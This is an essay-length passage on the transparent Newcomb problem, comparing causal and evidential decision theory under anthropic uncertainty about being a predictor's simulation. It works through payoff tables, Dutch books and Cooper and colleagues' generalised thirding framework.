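3. Whether anyone sees o can't depend on what the agent would do on seeing it. The division in step 1 therefore affects every act equally, and the worlds in which nobody sees o are the same whichever act she chooses.
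4. The best act under EDT is therefore the one with the highest expected payoff as judged beforehand, given the rest of her policy.

Step 3 depends on the predictor simulating the agent. Under the standard rule, the simulated copy always sees a full box, so someone sees one whatever the agent would do. Without the simulation, whether anyone sees a full box depends on what the agent would do if she saw one. Step 3 then fails, and the evidentialist goes back to taking both boxes.

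The payoffs for a fallible predictor confirm this. Suppose the predictor always simulates the agent with a full box, and a careless assistant does the opposite of what it asks one time in a hundred. She would two-box on an empty box, and she now sees a full one:

| Rule | One-boxing | Two-boxing | Advantage of one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double halfing | $990,010 | $11,000 | $979,010 |
| SIA | $994,980 | $20,802 | $974,178 |

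The double halfer's figures equal what the conformist and the two-boxer expect before anyone looks. Both figures are higher under SIA because a second observer sees the million when the real box is full, but an agent who uses SIA still prefers one-boxing by a wide margin.

The best policy always passes Oesterheld's test, but worse policies can pass it too. For example, always two-boxing passes when the predictor tests both scenes and leaves the box empty by default, because the test changes only one choice at a time. Tewolde and colleagues use the same condition to define equilibria for EDT with double halfing, and show that finding even one such equilibrium is NP-hard in general.

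### White rooms and black rooms

An evidentialist may reasonably think that one choice is correlated with another. Conitzer shows that this can expose her to a Dutch book whether she is a halfer or a thirder.

In his case, Beauty always wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday she doesn't remember Monday. One fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's, meaning black after white or white after black. She faces two bets:

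- Before the experiment, she can pay $20 for a ticket that pays $42 if the second coin lands "grey".
- Each time she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay $24 for a ticket that pays $33 if the second coin landed "opposite".

If she buys every ticket, she loses $2 whatever happens. If the coin lands "grey", she pays $44 and collects $42. If it lands "opposite", she buys the second ticket twice, pays $68 and collects $66.

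The first ticket is worth $21 to her, so she buys it. Suppose she then wakes in a white room. It may be Monday with a grey room to follow, Monday with a black room to follow, or Tuesday after a black room on Monday. Halfers and thirders agree that these are equally likely, because each involves two wakings, one of them in a white room. "Opposite" therefore has probability 2/3. A causalist values the second ticket at $22 and refuses it.

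For an evidentialist, buying the second ticket in a white room is evidence that she also buys it in a black one. If the coin landed "opposite", she gains $9 twice, and if it landed "grey", she loses $24. Her expected gain is (2/3) × $18 − (1/3) × $24, or $4, so she buys the ticket. Before the experiment, however, the expected result of always buying it is a loss of $3.

When she wakes in a white room, she can rule out a black Monday followed by a grey Tuesday, the one case in which buying in a black room would lose money. She therefore counts the gains from buying in black rooms but not the losses. Conitzer concludes that Briggs's evidential halfers were safe only because two mistakes cancelled out. They count an act's effects once for every similar waking, but fail to give more weight to worlds with more indistinguishable wakings. White and black wakings are similar but distinguishable,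 so only the first mistake remains here.

An evidentialist could avoid the loss by denying that her choice in a white room tells her anything about her choice in a black one. Conitzer finds this unreasonable. If you see Kim being kind to someone on her left, you would expect her to be kind to people on her right too. One could even add a brain scan showing that the colour of the room does not influence Beauty's decision. An imperfect link is also enough, since by his numbers she buys the ticket as long as doing so in a white room raises the probability of her doing so in a black one by more than a third.

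Memory loss isn't essential. Conitzer replaces Beauty with two women who think alike and share a bank account, one waking in the white rooms and the other in the black ones. If both are evidentialists, their account loses $2.

This is a serious problem for EDT, but it doesn't undermine the case for one-boxing when the predictor tests both scenes. In every world, one copy then sees a full box and another sees an empty one, so the agent's observation doesn't rule out any world. The white room's bias therefore can't arise, and the agent is right to count one-boxing in one scene as good news about the other if the two choices are correlated.

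### In defence of counting twice

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues that an evidentialist may follow SIA despite Briggs's Dutch book. If Beauty can commit herself on Sunday, she will see that the two bets together lose money and will commit to taking only the first. If she can't, then when she wakes she thinks tails twice as likely as heads, so the second bet is good by her own credences, whatever she bought on Sunday.

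The first half of this reply relies on the escrow again, so it is open to Meacham's objection that what someone would do with a chance to commit doesn't justify what she does without one. The second half is consistent, but it requires judging each choice only by what the agent believes at the time. An evidentialist who reasons this way, and is certain that she is real, will also take both boxes when she can see the million dollars. So this defence doesn't help someone who wants EDT to recommend the best policy in every case.

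The post makes a stronger argument against halfing. If halfing is attractive only because it works well with EDT, then someone unsure whether EDT or CDT is right would have to adjust her probability of tails to match her confidence in each theory, which is an odd way to form beliefs about a coin.

Double halfing can also fail. In an example adapted from the post, ten people sit in separate cubicles while a coin is tossed. If it lands heads, one of them, chosen at random, gets a red jacket, and if it lands tails, all ten do. Anyone in a red jacket may take a deal that wins $5 after heads and loses $1 after tails. Before the toss, a person who plans to take the deal expects to lose 25 cents.

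A double halfer in a red jacket gives heads a probability of 1/2. If she expects the others to choose as she does and cares equally about their money, she counts the loss after tails as $10 and refuses the bad deal. She accepts it if she cares only about her own money, and she may also accept it if she thinks the others' choices are only loosely connected with hers.

Double halfing therefore suits an evidentialist only if others who have her evidence choose as she does and she values their payoffs as much as her own. An exact simulation meets the first condition, and a copy who wants the real agent to be rich meets the second.

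### Two ways for an evidentialist to one-box

An evidentialist can use the escrow only if somebody offers it before she looks. But it works with any predictor whose forecast correlates with the deposit, even one that uses a brain scan and never creates a copy. With a perfect predictor, it gets her M under every simulation scheme.

Doubt about whether she is real can lead an evidentialist to one-box even while she is looking at the money, with no preparation or payment beforehand. However, the predictor's method must leave her a real chance of being the simulation. The result also depends on the predictor's rule for filling the box. If the predictor tests both the full-box and empty-box scenes and leaves the box empty by default, she may get only $1,000 unless she sees her two choices as linked. If she doesn't, she would pay up to $999,000 beforehand to be bound to one-boxing. Under the standard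 rule, she would pay nothing, because she already expects to one-box on a full box.

The tickle defence also affects the two routes differently. An evidentialist who accepts it declines the escrow once the predictor has filled the box or left it empty. Under the standard rule, though, she still one-boxes when she sees a full box if she might be the copy.

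## Checking whether the simulation argument applies

An agent who sees that Box B is full has reason, under either theory, to leave the thousand only if she might be the predictor's copy. In the main case, a chance of more than one in a thousand is enough. Dawn Drescher's confidence in indexical uncertainty, in *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, depends on the predictor running simulations, and most statements of the problem don't say that it does. The agent would have to check several things, starting with whether anyone simulates her.

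### Predictors that do not simulate

A predictor might read the agent's genes, look up what she did in similar situations, or compare her with thousands of people like her. None of these methods creates a copy of her who looks at the boxes. If she knows the predictor works this way, she knows she is real, and the usual verdicts in favor of two-boxing apply again.

Aaronson and *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* reply that a reliable predictor has to simulate the agent, because she could base her choice on anything in her mind that the predictor couldn't otherwise follow. This is a good argument about a predictor that is right even about people who try to trick it. But most people wouldn't try, and a gene reader that was right 75% of the time would be accurate enough to make one-boxing on a full box the better policy.

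The predictor's method can matter even when its track record stays the same. Neal considers Ahmed's case, in which the agent also bets on whether the prediction was right, and supposes that the predictor simulates her thoughts. He finds that one-boxing and betting that the prediction was right is then ratifiable under CDT, with a payoff close to $125. Suppose she is equally likely to be the copy or the real agent. Switching to two-boxing and betting against the prediction gains $50 if she is real, but costs the real agent $200 if she is the copy. An agent who knew that the predictor had only read her genes would expect only the $50 gain from switching.

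### Identifying with a prediction

Cooper and colleagues offer a bolder reply, that whether an agent should identify with something may depend only on how that thing behaves. If a prediction always matches what she does, she might treat it as an exact copy of herself, even if the predictor made it without running a simulation.

A "dependant" is anything whose behaviour varies with the agent's policy, and a dependence function F describes how it varies. When a fixed number of imaginary simulations would reproduce F exactly, the agent can reason as if those simulations existed. This works when F is a polynomial in the probabilities of her acts with no negative coefficients. It fails for a predictor that fills the box with probability 4p(1 − p), where p is her chance of one-boxing. That predictor never fills the box for a sure two-boxer, so if all the simulations two-box, the box must be empty.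 But the predictor always fills the box for an agent who one-boxes with probability 1/2, and simulations of her might all two-box by chance, which would leave the box empty.

For such cases they propose "generalised generalised thirding", an extension of SIA (generalised thirding). Each dependant has a weight ρ and a transformation function τ. Suppose the agent shifts her policy π by a tiny amount ε towards an act a. The dependant's behaviour then moves towards τ(a), at ρ times the rate at which her own policy is moving:

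F(π + ε(a − π)) ≈ F(π) + ερ[τ(a) − F(π)]

Her probability of being in a position s is

P(s | π) = ρ(s) × N(s) / Σ ρ(s′) × N(s′)

where N(s) is the expected number of times the position comes up and ρ(s) is the weight of whichever dependant acts there. If she takes act a in that position, she assumes that the dependant will behave according to τ(a). For exact copies, each weight can be 1 and τ can leave the act unchanged, which gives back SIA.

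Their main theorem applies whenever F is differentiable, which roughly means that F has a definite slope at every policy. In that case, as with exact copies, a policy is ratifiable under CDT with these beliefs exactly when no small change to it brings a first-order gain, so the ex ante optimal policy is always ratifiable.

In one of their examples, the identical twins Dorothea and Theodora have robbed a bank, and each must decide whether to testify against the other. Theodora decides twice, without remembering the first time, and counts as silent only if she stays silent both times. For Dorothea, the outcome is worth 5 if only she testifies, 3 if neither does, 2 if both do, and 0 if only Theodora does. Dorothea has taken a drug that makes her choose at random one time in five. If Dorothea would otherwise stay silent with probability p, Theodora stays silent both times with probability 0.8p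 + 0.1. Dorothea's best policy is always to stay silent.

Cooper and colleagues give Dorothea's own decision a weight of 0.8 and each of Theodora's a weight of 2, so Dorothea's probability of being herself is 0.8/4.8, or 1/6. Silence lowers Dorothea's payoff by 2 if she is herself and raises it by 0.6 on average if she is Theodora, so the expected gain from silence is 1/6. Dorothea therefore reaches the best policy by thinking that she is probably her sister.

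The transparent problem needs one more step because the agent may see either a full or an empty box. Cooper and colleagues find the weights and transformation functions separately for each thing she might see, holding fixed what she would do if she saw anything else, and the theorem still applies.

Suppose that a gene reader follows the standard rule with 99% accuracy, and that the agent is a conformist, who one-boxes only when Box B is full. When she sees a full box, she can give the prediction a weight of 1 and treat one-boxing as filling the box with probability 0.99 and two-boxing as filling it with probability 0.01. Her probability of being the prediction is then 1/1.99, or about 50.3%, as it would be if the predictor had simulated her and a careless assistant had made the errors. One-boxing is ahead by about $491,000. (These figures are a new calculation from their definitions.)

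A weight of 2 is also allowed. Her probability of being the prediction then rises to about 67%. Two-boxing there lowers the chance of a full box only from 0.99 to 0.50, and one-boxing is ahead by about $327,000. The weight never changes which policies are ratifiable, but it changes what she believes about herself, and nothing about the gene reader favours one weight over another. If the predictor runs real simulations, the agent can at least ask how many it ran.

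Cooper and colleagues say openly that they are looking for beliefs that would justify good policies. They show that a causalist could hold such beliefs, but not that she should. Their method also supports conclusions that most causalists don't want. In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion is correlated with smoking, so the same reasoning could lead her to assign some probability to being her own lesion, and therefore to give up smoking. To avoid this, she would need the tickle defence or some principled way to say which correlations count.

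### Carlsmith's objection

Carlsmith (2021), in *Can you control the past?*, argues that CDT is wrong and that uncertainty about who one is cannot save it. He one-boxes in the ordinary problem, and he doubts that this should depend on whether he might be a model the predictor is using. He relies instead on an imagined case in which he practises with toy money and finds, every time, that one-boxing goes with a full box and two-boxing with an empty one. After enough rounds, he would feel that he could decide what the box contained. He concedes that the practice rounds are most persuasive if the predictor has a very detailed model of him, because with nothing at stake he would choose in various arbitrary ways.

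His main case has no predictor. Two agents are identical deterministic programs, far apart and with identical inputs. Each can either send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for itself, and each cares only about its own money. They are certain to choose alike, so they will get either a million each or a thousand each. Under CDT, each takes the thousand, because its choice can't affect the other's. Being unsure which agent it is doesn't change this, since taking the thousand is better for either one.

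This is a strong objection to CDT as a general theory, but it doesn't show that a causalist would be wrong to leave the thousand in Box A when she thinks she may be a simulation. Generalised generalised thirding answers the complaint that simulation shouldn't matter, but it requires beliefs that Carlsmith would probably find stranger than the control over the past he is willing to accept. He suspects that a good theory would have agents follow something like the policy they would have wanted to commit to, but he admits it is unclear what state of knowledge they should judge that policy from.

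### Copies that the agent can tell apart

A predictor can simulate the agent and still leave her certain that she is real. Cooper and colleagues mention twins in a prisoner's dilemma who wear differently coloured shoes. The shoes don't affect how either twin reasons, so their choices still match. But each twin can tell which one she is by looking at her shoes, and under CDT she then defects.

Similarly, suppose a fault in the simulation program turns the copy's shoes red, while the real agent's are blue. The real agent knows about the fault, but the copy doesn't and thinks she is real. Each would take both boxes on seeing a million dollars, because each is sure that the prediction has already been made. The predictor sees the copy take both and leaves Box B empty, so the real agent gets $1,000 and the prediction is right.

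If the copy knew about the fault too, she would one-box for the real agent's sake. The real agent would then find the million and take both boxes, and the predictor would be wrong about her. A good record of predictions is therefore evidence that copies don't know they are copies, as Treutlein's point about useful simulations suggests, but it isn't evidence that real people can't tell they are real.

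Cooper and colleagues deliberately allow an agent to give some probability to being a dependant with different observations. This restores the best policy, but an agent looking at blue shoes must then think she may be someone looking at red ones. An easier reply is that clues are rarely conclusive. A one-boxer who sees a full box starts with even odds of being the copy. If she then notices a detail that is L times likelier to appear in reality than in a simulation, her probability of being the copy falls to 1/(1 + L), and one-boxing remains the better choice if L is below 999. A slightly odd texture on the wall wouldn't change her choice.

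### Selfish simulations

The argument so far assumes that the copy wants the real agent to be rich. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* defends this preference only as a sensible one to build into an agent. Carlsmith replies that a simulation can consistently care only about itself, especially if the predictor will switch it off as soon as it has chosen. Armstrong's report, *Anthropic decision theory*, makes the general point that agents decide differently depending on whether they are selfish or altruistic towards each other.

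Suppose that a perfect predictor shows one copy a full box, and that both the copy and the real agent value only their own winnings. The copy might receive nothing whatever she does, or she might enjoy the simulated money she takes until the simulation ends. For a selfish agent who expects to one-box and sees a full box, the results are:

| What the copy values | Under CDT | Under EDT |
|---|---|---|
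| Nothing, since she gets nothing | Two-boxing ahead by $500 | One-boxing ahead by $500,000 |
| The simulated money she takes | Two-boxing ahead by $1,000 | Two-boxing ahead by $1,000 |

In the first row, the causalist gains $1,000 by two-boxing if she is real, which has probability 1/2, and has nothing at stake if she is the copy. The only ratifiable policy is then to always two-box on seeing a full box, and the real agent gets $1,000. In the second row, she gains by taking the extra $1,000 whether she is real or the copy.

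In the first row, the evidentialist leaves the thousand even though she doesn't care about anyone else. If she one-boxes, she has an even chance of being the real person and getting a million dollars, whereas if she two-boxes, she must be the copy and gets nothing. One-boxing is better for her only because it is evidence that she may be the real person. If the tickle defence is right, she already has this evidence before she acts, and she takes both boxes like the causalist.

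Complete selfishness is a strong assumption, though. Let w be the value the copy puts on a dollar for the real agent, relative to a dollar for herself. If the copy gets nothing herself and the odds are even, CDT favors one-boxing when w(M − K) exceeds K, so w need only exceed 1/999. If she also enjoys the simulated money, w has to be about twice that. A copy who cared about the real agent at least a hundredth as much as about herself would one-box in either case. The problem also disappears if the million is for a cause that she and the real agent both support.

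Generalised generalised thirding also implicitly assumes concern for the real agent. Cooper and colleagues attach utility to the final outcome for one particular agent, so Dorothea still wants a good result for Dorothea even when she thinks she is probably Theodora. Carlsmith stipulates that each of his programs wants money for itself, whichever program it is. If each instead cared about one particular program's money, as Dorothea cares about Dorothea's result, CDT would have them send the million.

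### Could one be a prediction?

The agent can be the simulation only if the simulation has experiences like hers. A gene reader's calculation presumably has no experiences, and a partial copy of the kind Leong describes may have none either.

Neal's functionalism would make the simulation argument apply to a detailed enough simulation. The suggestion that only behaviour matters would extend it to any accurate forecast. Her experience is excellent evidence about whether she is in fact a prediction. Whether she should choose as if the prediction were hers is a separate question, and any answer to it is a principle of choice that needs its own defence.

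Some writers think the first question is badly posed. *Notes on "Can you control the past"*, a response to Carlsmith, considers someone about to split into one person who sees heads and another who sees tails. It says there is no fact before the split about which of them she is, and guesses that other ways of existing in several places at once are similar. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Vladimir Nesov suggests that the agent is the algorithm, not any one of the instances that run it. He points out that a policy can determine which instances exist as well as what they do. For example, a grandfather might have children only if he predicts that his grandchildren will one-box.

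The view that an agent is an algorithm running in both the simulation and the real situation fits the transparent problem well, because her policy helps determine whether anybody real ever sees a full box. However, someone who accepts this view has largely given up the causalist's argument, which requires her to be either the copy or the real agent without knowing which. Her position is close to functional decision theory, and she can one-box without estimating the probability that she is the copy.

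An agent who thinks the first question makes sense can instead treat its answer as one more uncertainty. Suppose she knows that a perfect predictor simulates her, and let m be the probability that the simulation has experiences like hers. If she expects to one-box and sees a full box, her probability of being the copy is m/(1 + m) under SIA and m/2 under SSA. One-boxing then has the higher expected value under CDT if m is above 0.1% with SIA, or 0.2% with SSA, so this doubt gives her a reason to take the thousand only if she is almost certain that the simulation has no such experiences.

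### Predictions that jump

The theorem about weights requires the prediction to vary smoothly with the agent's probabilities, but the best policy depends on how fast it varies. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) shows this for the opaque problem. Let t be the chance that the agent two-boxes and q(t) the chance that the predictor expects her to. Her expected payoff is tK + [1 − q(t)]M. If q always rises more than K/M times as fast as t, she should never two-box. If it always rises more slowly than that, she should always two-box. Otherwise the best policy may be to two-box with a probability between 0 and 1, as it is for the agent who exploits a predictor that follows the majority of a thousand simulations.

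A predictor could also react to any chance at all, however small. Its prediction then jumps, and the slope at the jump is undefined. Cooper and colleagues prove that no reasonable theory of self-locating beliefs can always rescue CDT in such cases. They use two definitions:

- A theory is faithful if, whenever an exact copy of the agent has some chance of existing, the agent gives some probability to being that copy. She must also think that taking an act makes the copy more likely to take it than any other act of hers would.
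- A theory is fanciful if, in some problem, the agent gives some probability to being in a situation that her own policy makes impossible.

There is a decision problem whose only ex ante optimal policy isn't ratifiable under CDT with any theory that is faithful and not fanciful. In their example, someone gives the agent a bottle of wine. The day before, a demon predicted whether there was any chance that she would drink it, and poisoned it if there was. Good wine is worth 1 to her, not drinking is worth 0, and drinking poison is worth −100. The proof runs as follows:

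1. The best policy is never to drink, for a payoff of 0. With any positive chance of drinking, the wine is poisoned and her expected payoff is negative.
2. Suppose she expects never to drink. The demon then leaves the wine alone. Since her beliefs aren't fanciful, she gives no probability to having a poisoned bottle in front of her.
3. She may give some probability to being the demon's prediction. In that case her act might poison the wine, but she expects the real agent not to drink it. The payoff is 0 either way, so she is indifferent.
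4. Since her beliefs are faithful, she also gives some probability to being the real agent with a good bottle. In that case drinking is better than not drinking.
5. Drinking therefore looks better overall, and she doesn't want to keep to the best policy.

Generalised generalised thirding is faithful and not fanciful, but it doesn't apply here because the chance of poison jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as she has any chance of drinking.

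A demon that works by running simulations couldn't behave like this. Suppose it runs N simulations and poisons the wine if any copy drinks. Then the best policy is to drink with a probability of about 1/(202N), or about 1 in 200,000 for a thousand simulations, which is small enough that probably no copy will drink. This policy is ratifiable under CDT with SIA, so the conflict arises only if the demon can detect every positive probability, perhaps by reading the agent's source code.

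In one version of the transparent problem, Nozick's rule about random choice applies to the full box, so the predictor fills Box B only for an agent who is certain to one-box on seeing it full. The chance that the box is full therefore jumps when her probability of one-boxing reaches 1. The wine proof doesn't carry over to this version, because step 3 fails. The prediction still matters a great deal to an agent who always one-boxes. If she gave even odds to being the prediction, and thought that two-boxing as the prediction would empty the box, she would one-box. But because there is no slope at the jump, she can't derive those beliefs from weights and transformation functions, and would need some other reason to hold them.

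Cooper and colleagues also assume that the agent and her copies randomise independently. Suppose she can pay $1 to take one of two boxes, and a predictor has put $3 in whichever box her copy didn't take. If the copy took neither, the predictor chose a box at random. With independent coin tosses, she does best to pick a box at random, for an average gain of 50 cents. If her coin and the copy's always land the same way, she does best to take neither. But whatever she believes about the copy, she expects at least one box to be worth more than $1 if she is real, so under CDT she won't abstain. This problem doesn't arise in the main case, where the best policy doesn't involve randomising.

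### The minimum useful chance of simulation

Suppose the predictor simulates the agent with probability s. In the simulation, it shows the copy a full Box B, and it fills the real one only if the copy takes just that box. If it doesn't run the simulation, it tosses a fair coin to decide whether to fill Box B. How large must s be for one-boxing on a full box to be the better policy?

The conformist finds the box full with probability s + (1 − s)/2, which is (1 + s)/2. Before anyone looks, her expected payoff is

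(1 + s)/2 × M + (1 − s)/2 × K

The two-boxer finds it full with probability (1 − s)/2 and always takes the thousand, so her expected payoff is

(1 − s)/2 × M + K

The conformist is ahead by

sM − (1 + s)/2 × K

and this is positive when s exceeds K/(2M − K). That is 1/1,999, or about 0.05%. In the opaque problem the corresponding figure is 0.1%, because a one-boxer there always gives up the thousand. The conformist gives it up only when she sees the million, which is about half the time.

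An agent who is already looking at a full box may need a higher chance of simulation before she leaves the thousand. The thresholds below are new calculations. For CDT they show when a policy of always one-boxing on a full box is ratifiable:

| How she judges | One-boxing on a full box is better if s exceeds |
|---|---|
| Ex ante | 1/1,999 (0.05%) |
| CDT with SIA | 1/1,997 (0.05%) |
| CDT with SSA | 1/999 (0.1%) |
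| EDT with SIA or double halfing | 1/1,999 (0.05%) |
| EDT with SSA | 1/1,000 (0.1%) |

The first two rows differ very slightly because the best policy between 1/2,001 and 1/1,997 is to randomise. The gap for SSA is larger, and it is one of the few places where the choice of rule matters when a million dollars is at stake. If s is 0.07%, an agent who follows SSA mistakenly takes both boxes, but loses only about $200 on average.

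More money is at stake if the predictor's other method is accurate. Suppose that it usually reads her genes and fills the box with a probability equal to her probability of one-boxing on seeing it full, and that it simulates her only one time in 2,000. Its forecasts are excellent, but someone who expects to one-box has only about one chance in 2,000 of being the copy, so under CDT she prefers to take both. The ratifiable policy with SIA is to one-box about half the time, which is worth about $500,000 when she could have had $1 million. She can't learn from the predictor's record how often it simulates, which is what she needs to know.

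She will seldom know this, and her doubts about the predictor's method combine with her doubts about simulated experience. Suppose she expects to one-box and is sure that the forecast is accurate, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it came from a simulation and a 10% chance that such a simulation would have experiences. Her probability of being the copy is then about 0.5% under SSA and 1% under SIA, and one-boxing is still better by roughly $4,000 and $9,000 respectively. If she also thinks that a copy, who gets nothing herself, would value the real agent's money a tenth as much as her own, two-boxing is better by about $500 under SSA and $1 under SIA.
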